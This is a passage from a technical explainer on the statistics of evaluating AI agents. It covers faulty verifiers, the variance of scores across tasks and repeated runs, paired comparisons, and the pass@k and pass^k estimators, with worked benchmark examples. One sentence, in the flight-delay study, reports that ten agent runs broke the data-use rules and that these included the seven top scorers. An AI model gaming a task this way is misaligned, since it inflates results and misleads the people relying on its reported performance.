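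For WorkArena, Abrich stored the flag outside the page so that it survived submission. This version of the check rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

A repair can also introduce new errors. WebArena Verified, for example, checks the requests that the browser sent. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* describes an agent that creates a forum post through the site's API. The post appears on the forum, but the verifier would fail the run because the browser never sent the expected request. The paper's team therefore scored this agent on its answers and the site's final state. They also judged 42 of the 623 single-site tasks to be ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably, even after the revision.

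H Company, the developer of the web agent *Surfer 2* and its panel of five judges, puts the error rate of evaluation by language models at 5 to 10%. If each judge erred on 10% of answers independently of the others, at least three of the five would be wrong on only

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.9\%$$

of answers. Five copies of one model with the same prompt probably share many of their errors, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller than the formula suggests.

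A panel also cannot correct a wrong reference answer. H Company changed the labels of 71 of the 812 tasks, including one where the correct number of orders was 21, not 24. Its agent scored 67.4% with the original labels and 69.6% with the corrected ones. A developer who edits the answer key for its own agent may be quicker to spot errors that lower the score, so publishing both figures was useful.

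Princeton researchers simply removed the faulty τ-bench airline tasks and use the remaining 26 of the original 50 for their main results. This avoids arguments about how to fix each task, but it leaves fewer tasks to average over, and they may not be representative of the full set.

Automatically written verifiers cannot yet replace these repairs. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers that Zhang and colleagues generated with the model GLM-5.2 rejected 97% of the do-nothing runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. With s at 45%, an agent that solved every task the same way as the reference would score 45%.

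Even extensive human review leaves some errors. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The screening ruled out 68.3%, and the final 500 came from the rest. A year later, researchers found that the tests for 26 of the 500, about 5%, still accepted incorrect repairs. According to Zhu and colleagues, such gaps in the tests put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

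## Whether one run per task is enough

Even with a perfect verifier, a score depends partly on luck, because the benchmark could have contained other tasks and the agent could have done better or worse on the same ones. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by adding tasks or running each one more than once. There is a good statistical argument for running each task only once, a common practice that Bjarnason and colleagues consider unsound.

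### The variance of a score

Suppose an evaluator picks M tasks at random from a large population, such as all the requests that customers might send to Dana's shop, and runs each one N times. The aim is to estimate the agent's success rate on the whole population. The agent passes task i with probability pᵢ, and two quantities determine how uncertain the estimate is:

- τ² is the variance of pᵢ across tasks. It is large when the agent finds some tasks easy and others hard.
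- q is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single pass or fail on one task. A task adds nothing to q if the agent always passes or always fails it, and adds most if the agent passes half the time.

The variance of the score follows in three steps:

1. One run of task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of N independent runs has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. Across all tasks, this comes to q/N on average.
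2. The choice of task was also random, which adds the variance τ². A task's average therefore has a total variance of τ² + q/N.
3. The score is the mean of M independent task averages, and taking the mean divides the variance by M.

$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\tau^2 + q/N}{M}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this split to language models, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives it in full for agents.

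Now suppose the evaluator can afford B runs in total. Then M = B/N, and the variance becomes

$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{N\tau^2 + q}{B}$$

For a fixed total number of runs, increasing the number of runs per task, N, can only increase the variance of the average score, so N = 1 is best. Another run of an old task averages out only the agent's luck, while a run of a new task also averages out differences in difficulty.

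One run per task is also enough to estimate the margin of error for this purpose. With pass or fail results, τ² + q always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the population success rate. The evaluator can therefore use the score to estimate the variance as μ(1 − μ)/M, without knowing τ² and q separately.

### An example with 500 tasks

Suppose an agent always passes 30% of the tasks in the population, never passes another 30%, and passes the remaining 40% half the time. Its success rate is 50%. The success rates of the first two groups each differ from that average by 0.5, so τ² = 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15. Only the last group's results vary from run to run, so q = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The table gives the standard error, the square root of the variance, for five ways of testing this agent. The score will be within two standard errors of the true success rate about 95% of the time.

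| Total runs | Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 4.1 points |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 5.7 points |
| 2,500 | 500 | 5 | 1.8 points |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 | 1.0 points |

An evaluator who has run 500 tasks once each could reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.0 by running 2,000 new tasks once each. Using those 2,000 runs to repeat the original tasks would reduce it only to 1.8, and even unlimited repeats would leave it at 1.7.

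Measurements on real models support the argument. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the most variable one. These models wrote each program in one response at a low temperature. An agent that takes dozens of steps has more opportunities to be lucky or unlucky, so repeating its runs may help more.

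### When tasks are scarce or fixed

The argument depends on a new task costing no more than another run of an old one, but good tasks are scarce. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists 66 tasks, down from 74 in the previous version. Good tasks can also be expensive. The STAGE-Claw tasks, for example, cost 35 to 40 dollars each.

Zhou and colleagues show how to take this cost into account. For a fixed amount of money, the most precise number of runs per task is

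$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{q}{\tau^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new task}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

For the agent above, if a new task costs 40 dollars and a run costs 1 dollar, N* is √(0.667 × 40), or about 5 runs per task. If new tasks were free, the formula would give zero, so in practice each task would get one run.

Most evaluators compare agents on an existing benchmark instead of writing their own tasks, which changes the quantity they are estimating. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the tasks in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar tasks. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so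 τ² drops out and the variance is q/(MN). With the 500 tasks above, the standard error is 1.4 points after one run of each task and 0.6 after five, and further runs bring it toward zero.

Leaderboards usually compare agents on one fixed set of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, which covers 89 tasks, lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.5 at 83.2%, each with a margin of error of more than 2 points. The 0.6-point gap is about half a task, so a single run of each task could not produce it.

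But a precise score on a fixed benchmark gives little information about performance on other tasks. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who wants to know which agent will handle next month's customers better needs an estimate for the whole population of tasks, and adding tasks still improves that estimate more than adding runs.

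### What a single run cannot show

Two agents can both have a 50% success rate on a 500-task benchmark even if one always passes the same 250 tasks and fails the rest, while the other passes each task half the time. One run per task can't distinguish them, because both pass about 250 tasks. On a second run, the first agent's results would be the same, while the second agent's would change on about half the tasks.

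A developer could use the first agent safely by giving it only the tasks it can do, but no choice of tasks would make the second agent reliable. The correct margin of error for benchmark accuracy is zero for the first agent and 2.2 points for the second. Single runs show the sum τ² + q, but not τ² or q separately.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that a confidence interval based on one run per task has to stay wide to be valid in every case. One run per task gives the exact score if all runs of each task agree, but the evaluator can't know that they do. Repeating some of the tasks is enough to fix this. In their example, an evaluator with a budget of 1,100 runs for 880 coding tasks runs each task once, repeats 220 chosen at random, and counts how often the two runs disagree.

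Two runs of task i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the disagreement rate estimates q. In the 500-task example, repeating 125 tasks should produce about 25 disagreements, a rate of 20%, which gives the correct q of 0.10. Cheng and colleagues tested their method on recorded outputs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. In 15 of 16 model configurations, it gave narrower intervals on average than choosing the 1,100 outputs purely at random, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

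Extra runs help most on tasks whose outcome varies. In the 500-task example, they are useful only on the 200 tasks that the agent passes half the time. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage method that starts with a few runs of every task and uses the results to allocate the remaining runs.

An evaluator could also offset the extra runs by dropping some tasks, but how many can be dropped depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public results and found that 15% of the tasks would have been enough to decide which of two agents was better on AppWorld, compared with 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

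### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues provide the largest measurement of how much luck affects agents' scores. They tested three models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, its recommended setting and 0, which makes 12 configurations. Each configuration completed ten sweeps, or attempts at the whole benchmark, for 60,000 runs in total.

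The gap between the best and worst sweep ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. These are five of the configurations:

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean | Worst sweep | Best sweep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
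| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

The gap between the best and worst of ten sweeps overstates the noise in a typical comparison. The standard deviation between sweeps was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two sweeps by the same agent would differ by about 1.7 points on average. Noise of that size could still produce many of the 2-point improvements that papers report.

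Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and increased it in some. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's mean score on nano-agent by 11 points. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it changes the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. Lowering it can also turn run-to-run variance into variance between tasks, which more runs cannot average out. For example, a model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at temperature 1 would always be right at temperature 0, and one that answers correctly 40% of the time would always be wrong.

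In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a repair to the web framework Django were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Runs of DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0.

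The agents in this study were far from perfect, so their scores had more room to vary by chance. An agent with a 95% success rate has a q of at most 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the standard deviation of its score between sweeps of 500 tasks could not exceed 1 point. But the best agents on such a benchmark may differ by less than a point.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer runs a new agent and an old one through the whole benchmark n times each to see whether the new one scores higher. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

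The developer also has to choose two error rates. Bjarnason and colleagues use the customary ones, a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. For a normal distribution these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so Δ has to be at least 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

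With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 15.7 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, or 9 sweeps. Detecting 1 point takes 15.7 × 2.25 = 35.3, or 36. Both match the team's published figures, and so do the other entries here:

| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 8 sweeps | 36 sweeps | 51 sweeps |
| 2 points | 2 sweeps | 9 sweeps | 13 sweeps |
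| 5 points | 1 sweep | 2 sweeps | 3 sweeps |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Nine sweeps of 500 tasks are 4,500 runs per agent, and 36 sweeps are 18,000. With one sweep per agent and σ at 1.5, the smallest gain the developer could reliably detect is about 6 points.

The formula treats σ as known. A developer who has to estimate it from the same sweeps needs about one more sweep per agent, and can't estimate it from a single sweep. The formula also assumes that scores are normally distributed. Eleven of the team's 12 configurations passed a normality test, although ten sweeps are too few to detect moderate departures. More importantly, σ measures only the variation between runs. Thirty-six sweeps can establish that one agent is a point better on these 500 repairs, but not that it is better at repairing software in general.

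Developers who don't know σ in advance can add runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget is spent, as Ortin (2026) proposes in *SafeLLM4SE*. Estimating how often an agent passes one particular task can take many runs this way. With the interval Ortin recommends for pass or fail results, a margin of about 5 percentage points either way takes 35 runs if the agent passes every time and about 380 if it passes half the time.

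### Fifty-two runs on one task

A company may care about only one task, which it will give to the agent repeatedly. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied such a case in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Each agent received a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers scored the finished program on a million flights the agent had not seen. The score was the AUC, the probability that the program rates a random late flight as more likely to be late than a random punctual one.

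One study ran six agents 52 times each, combining three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven that scored highest. Without those ten, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456. The median agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 from run to run, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest averages.

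Small comparisons were therefore unreliable. When the researchers compared two agents with the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They used the formula above, with 15.7 rounded up to 16, to estimate that detecting the widest gap between scaffolds would take about 39 runs per agent with one model and 113 with another.

Large effects were much easier to see. Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program. Over 52 runs per agent, switching to a larger model clearly raised the average score, although the smaller model scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

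The study also shows that extra runs on one year's data cannot reveal how well the results hold for another year. The million test flights were from 2006, the same year as the data the agents had used to check their experiments. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained, and the spread between the six agents' averages fell from 0.0095 to 0.0021. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka add that evaluators cannot use their results to judge whether a few runs on each of many tasks are enough, because that design answers a different question.

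### Counting repeated runs as new tasks

Evaluators who repeat their tasks often miscalculate the margin of error by treating every run as independent. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated results for 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where the success rate is 48.25%. Treating all 400 results as independent gives a standard error of √(0.4825 × 0.5175 / 400), or 0.025. The correct figure for a wider population of tasks is 0.073, almost three times as large. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 34% to 63%, not 43% to 53%.

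The mistaken standard error treats the 400 runs as if they came from 400 different tasks, when there are only 20. If a task is easy, all 20 of its runs are likely to pass, and we learn little about other tasks from them. In this simulation, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 400 runs estimate the average success rate about as precisely as single runs of 55 different tasks would. With 100 runs per task, the mistaken standard error would shrink to about 0.011, while the correct one would barely change.

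The evaluator can fix this by averaging the runs of each task, then dividing the standard deviation of the 20 averages by √20.

The pooled figure is too large for benchmark accuracy. In the simulation it is 0.025, while luck alone gives a standard error of 0.020. Zhou and colleagues found larger discrepancies with real models, where pooled intervals were typically about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

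Tasks can also be too similar to count separately. Miller describes a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, where accounting for this similarity tripled the standard error. The same applies to the three variants of each AppWorld template, so an evaluator should treat each template as one unit.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's average from the other's on each task and then average the differences. Miller recommends this paired comparison because agents tend to find the same tasks hard. Subtracting removes the difficulty they share:

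$$\text{Var(difference)} = \frac{\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B) + (q_A + q_B)/N}{M}$$

The covariance measures how closely the two agents' success probabilities rise and fall together. If both agents have τ² = 0.15 and q = 0.10, like the one in the 500-task example, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The standard errors of the difference are then as follows.

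| Runs per task | Ignoring the pairing | Paired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |

Pairing adds no cost and makes repeated runs more useful. Going from one run per task to five reduces the unpaired standard error by 18% and the paired one by 38%, because luck between runs accounts for more of the variance left after pairing. At $40 per task and $1 per run, the best number of runs per task rises from about 5 for scoring one agent to about 8 for comparing two. If new tasks were free, one run on each of many tasks would still be best.

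Milletarì and Kundu applied paired comparison to a Qwen model before and after extra training, using the tasks of Thinkingbox-Bench. On the 104 booking tasks, the success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%. The two rates have standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so in an unpaired comparison the gain of 9.3 points would be less than two standard errors. The published standard error of the gain is 1.1 points. Random variation between runs would alone produce an error of about that size with 20 runs per task, so the published figure appears to apply to these 104 tasks and not to booking tasks in general. The model improved on 62 tasks and got worse on 24, which is better evidence that the training helps on booking tasks in general. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if the training had been as likely to hurt as to help.

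### Runs that affect one another

All these formulas assume independent runs. Some agents break this assumption because they save notes or skills from one task and use them in the next. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) compares three such methods with a plain web agent that keeps no memory. With memory, the results depend on the order of the tasks, and a browser crash on one task can change the memory the agent uses on all later ones. The evaluator can repeat a crashed task for the plain agent, but may have to restart the entire benchmark to properly repair a run with memory.

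For an agent with memory, each independent unit is a whole sweep that starts from an empty memory. Three sweeps of 187 shopping tasks give three independent scores, not 561 independent results. Hajimiri and colleagues ran three sweeps for each method and found that the plain agent could beat a given memory method in one sweep and lose to it in another, even with the same number of steps.

Server conditions can make runs correlated even when the agents share no memory. Suppose chance gives each sweep's score a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and server conditions shift all scores on a given day by an amount with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Averaging five sweeps from the same day reduces the chance variation but not the shift, so the standard error is √(1.4²/5 + 1²), or about 1.2 points. Running the five sweeps on different days reduces both, and the standard error falls to about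 0.8 points.

The results may not reveal such a link. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of each problem in one batch, and they note that their checks could not detect an influence that affected all five equally. Preventing the problem is better where possible. The developers of Terminal-Bench recalibrated the time, memory and processing power for each task in version 4.0, which reduced timeouts and errors.

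To compare agents, the evaluator can also alternate between them on the same machines, so that a slow server affects both. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this with their six agents, but they ran the larger model a day after the smaller one, so part of the larger model's advantage of 0.0091 could have come from a change at the provider. In an earlier, smaller test, the two models' runs overlapped in time, and the advantage was similar, at 0.0075.

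## Whether to report the average, any success in k runs or success in all k

Once an evaluator has several fresh runs of every task, there is more than one way to turn the passes into a score. The success rate averages them. Two other measures describe k runs of the same task: pass@k is the probability that at least one of them passes, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all of them do. For a task that the agent passes with probability p on each run,

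$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k score is the average of that measure over its tasks. Both measures equal the success rate when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, except on tasks that the agent always passes or always fails.

### What each measure is good for

The average predicts how much work an agent will do correctly. If next month's requests to Dana's shop resemble the benchmark, an agent with an average success rate of 55% will handle about 550 of every 1,000 correctly, and the staff will have to fix the other 450. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, still use the average as their main score for comparing agents.

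pass@k suits work where another attempt is cheap and someone can recognise a correct result. A programmer can have an agent write a function ten times, run the tests on each version and keep one that passes. Without the tests, the programmer would have to pick a version blindly, and the chance of getting a good one would be back at the average. Dana's refund is a poor fit for pass@k. A failed attempt may already have cancelled the mugs, and the shop, unlike a benchmark, doesn't restore its database before the next attempt. pass@k also rewards guessing. An agent that picks one of Dana's two orders at random has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.

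pass^k suits a service where many customers make the same request and every one of them needs a correct result. If the agent gets a request right 80% of the time, the chance that it serves five such customers correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The measure also spreads out agents that are nearly perfect. Two agents that pass every task 99% and 99.5% of the time look alike on average, but their pass^20 scores are 82% and 90%.

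Researchers use the word "reliability" for different measures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, uses it for pass@1, because the user of a deployed system sees a single answer. Yao and colleagues use it for pass^k. An agent with a "reliability" of 60% could be mediocre if the figure is pass@1, or very good if it is pass^20.

### Where pass@k and pass^k come from

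Both measures developed from research on programs that write code. *SPoC* (Kulal et al., 2019) reported the "success rate at B" of a system that turns pseudocode into working programs. This is the fraction of test problems for which the system found an accepted program within B trials. The trials were not independent attempts, because they were steps in a search that could use a compiler error to rule out later candidates.

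*PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark of Python problems, traces pass@k to this work. The early version counted a problem as solved if at least one of k generated programs passed every test. Generating exactly k programs makes the score noisy, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) instead generated a larger number of programs, n, counted the c correct ones and estimated pass@k from n and c.

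Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, with τ-bench in 2024. They argued that pass@k measures whether an agent can find a solution, while customer service needs consistency. Their GPT-4o agent passed about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

### Estimating both measures from the same runs

Suppose an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs. To estimate pass^5, imagine drawing 5 of the 10 runs at random without putting any back. The first is a pass with probability 8/10, which leaves 7 passes among 9 runs, and so on:

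$$\frac{8}{10}\times\frac{7}{9}\times\frac{6}{8}\times\frac{5}{7}\times\frac{4}{6} = 22.2\%$$

The general formula counts the sets of k runs that contain only passes and divides by the number of all sets of k runs. The estimator for pass@k does the same with failures and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

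An agent that passes 8 of 10 runs has an estimated pass^5 of 56/252, or 22.2%. An agent that passes 2 of 10 has an estimated pass@5 of 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Both estimators need at least k runs, and the same n runs can be used for every k up to n. An evaluator with 64 runs can therefore report pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64 without more runs.

For a benchmark, the evaluator applies the formula to each task and then averages. Here are the four shop tasks from the first section, with five runs each and k = 2:

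| Task | Passes in 5 runs | pass@2 | pass^2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the kettle | 4 | 100% | 60% |
| Change an address | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Refund one item of three | 2 | 70% | 10% |
| Refuse a late return | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 2.75 | 67.5% | 42.5% |

Pooling the runs first gives a different answer. With 11 passes in 20 runs, the formula would give a pass^2 of 28.9%. That figure includes pairs of runs from different tasks, such as one address change and one late return, but pass^2 should count only pairs from the same task.

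The n in the formula must also count whole runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows the error that results when software counts unit tests instead, using two invented agents that each submit a single program. One program passes 4 of 10 tests and the other passes 2 of 5. The formula then gives the agents a pass@5 of 97.6% and 100%, although each failed its only run and pass@5 can't be estimated from one run.

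### Why the shortcut is biased

Inserting the observed rate c/n into the definition of pass^k, instead of counting, gives too high an estimate. With 8 passes in 10 and k = 5, this shortcut gives 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, instead of 22.2%. It is equivalent to drawing runs from the ten and putting each one back, so the same passing run can count several times, whereas pass^5 describes five new runs.

The higher figure may still look more natural, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% does have a pass^5 of 32.8%. But the evaluator doesn't know the true rate. An agent with a true rate of 80% will pass anywhere from about 5 to 10 of its 10 runs, and an unbiased estimator has to come out right on average over all these possibilities:

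| Passes in 10 | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^5 | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 50% | 59.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 22.2% | 32.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 0.4% or less | 3.1% or less |
| Average | | 32.8% | 40.6% |

The unbiased estimates average 32.8%, which is the correct value, while the shortcut averages 40.6%. Milletarì and Kundu attribute the difference to the convexity of pᵏ. The curve gets steeper as p rises, so observing one pass too many raises the shortcut's result more than observing one too few lowers it.

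For a single task, the choice of estimator hardly matters, because with only ten runs, both estimators in this example are typically off by nearly 30 percentage points. Averaging over 500 such tasks reduces the random error of either to just over 1 point, but the shortcut's bias of 8 points remains.

For pass@k, the curve bends the other way, so the shortcut gives an estimate that is too low. With 2 passes in 10 runs, it gives a pass@5 of 67.2% instead of 77.8%. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remains even when the number of samples is more than five times k. A team using the shortcut could therefore raise its expected pass@k just by drawing more samples, or its expected pass^k by drawing fewer.

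### The same average, different agents

The average cannot separate the previous section's two agents with a 50% success rate, but both other measures can:

| | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always passes half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes every task half the time | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

Retries are useless for the first agent and very effective for the second, provided someone can recognise a success.

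For the second agent, pass^5 equals the average raised to the fifth power, 0.5⁵. For the first it doesn't, because the powers have to be taken task by task. Half of its tasks contribute 1⁵ = 1 and half contribute 0⁵ = 0, so the mean of the powers is 50%, while the power of the mean is again 3.1%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which applies classical reliability theory to agents, includes a proof that for k of 2 or more

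$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k \ge (\text{average})^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k \le 1-(1-\text{average})^k$$

with equality only if the success probability is the same throughout. Since pᵏ is never larger than p, pass^k also cannot exceed the average. For a refund agent with a success rate of 72%, pass^5 could therefore be anything from 19% to 72%, and no formula can narrow this down without results for individual tasks.

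For k = 2, pass^2 exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance of the success probability between tasks, τ² from the previous section. The agent in that section's 500-task example passes 30% of tasks every time and another 40% half the time, so its pass^2 is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. The square of its average, 0.5, is 0.25, and the difference of 0.15 equals its τ².

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends treating the gap as a warning sign that repeated runs share some hidden condition. On a benchmark with varied tasks, that condition is usually the task itself, so a large gap is normal and doesn't suggest that the runs of any one task influenced each other.

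### Twenty runs on 507 tasks

In 2026, Li and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of the three measures. They ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 business tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench, or 10,140 runs per model. In the headline results, pass^20 was much lower than the average, at 47.53% compared with 66.50% for Claude Opus 5 and 17.60% compared with 57.37% for Kimi-K3. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but its published pass^20 is 10.93%.

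The appendix states that the pass^20 figures come from the shortcut. When n and k are both 20, the unbiased estimate for a task is 1 if all 20 runs passed and 0 otherwise, so the unbiased score is simply the share of tasks with 20 passes. The team also published those counts, which makes it possible to check:

| Model | Average | Any of 20 | All 20, from the counts | pass^20 as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
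| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% (241 tasks) | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% (128) | 30.62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 45.56% (231) | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 13.41% (68) | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 7.50% (38) | 10.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 13.81% (70) | 15.53% |

The published figure for Claude Opus 5 matches its exact count, while the other models' figures are higher than their exact counts. Under the shortcut, a task with 19 passes in 20 runs still adds 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a success. Claude Opus 5 had mixed results on 160 tasks, which it passed about 60% of the time on average. Some of these tasks almost certainly came close to 20 passes, so its shortcut figure should be above 47.53%. The table therefore appears to mix the two estimators. The any-of-20 column, however, matches the counts for every model shown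 here.

The correction makes the drops steeper. Kimi-K3 falls from 57.37% to 13.41%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 51.70% to 7.50%, so the shortcut had inflated their scores by about a third and nearly a half, respectively. The order at the top doesn't change. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by ten tasks, but their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the lead may not hold on other tasks.

Li and colleagues chose the shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k passes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. The shortcut does separate the weakest models a little, giving Grok-4.3 a score of 0.72% although that model never passed any task 20 times. But a smaller k would have solved the problem without the bias. With 20 runs and k = 5, the unbiased estimate is above zero for every task with at least 5 passes.

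### What the averages hid

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ in much the same way as the two invented agents. Their averages are less than a point apart, but Kimi-K3's results varied much more between runs. It passed nearly every task at least once but few tasks in all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra always passed 231 tasks and never passed 147, so its outcome was the same in every run on 75% of the tasks, compared with 20% for Kimi-K3.

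A company that could identify the tasks GPT-6 Astra always passes could give those to the model and leave the rest to its staff. Kimi-K3 would be more useful to a company that can check each result and undo failed attempts, which is hard when the agent changes live customer records.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a more extreme case, with an average 25 points lower than Kimi-K3's even though it passed slightly more tasks in all 20 runs. Conversely, GPT-5.4's average is within about a point of Claude Opus 5's, but it passed only about half as many tasks in all 20 runs.

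Pass^20 also cannot be estimated from the average alone. If Claude Opus 5 had passed every task with a probability of 66.5%, its pass^20 would have been 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, and it would probably not have passed any task in all 20 runs. It passed 241, for an actual pass^20 of 47.53%. Under the same assumption, it would almost certainly not have failed any task in all 20 runs, but it failed 106. The model's failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks. It passed nearly half the tasks in every run, failed about a fifth in every run, and had mixed results on the remaining third.

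The 0.03% is the chance that the agent serves 20 customers without an error when their requests are drawn at random from tasks like these, whereas pass^20 concerns 20 customers with the same request. A manager who promises a day without errors needs the 0.03%, and one who is deciding which requests to automate needs results for each type of request.

Twenty passes also don't prove that a task is safe to automate. An agent with a true success rate of 95% on a task passes all 20 runs 36% of the time, so a longer test would probably turn up failures on some of the 241 tasks. After 20 passes in 20 runs, the 95% lower confidence limit for the true rate is only 86%. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, the usual formula for the standard error gives zero in this case, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

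### How the measures change a comparison

Even three runs can be enough for the choice of measure to matter. Hajimiri and colleagues, who compared a plain web agent with three methods that add memory or skills, also counted the tasks that passed in any or all of the three sweeps. These are two of their results for GPT-5.4-mini on 187 shopping tasks:

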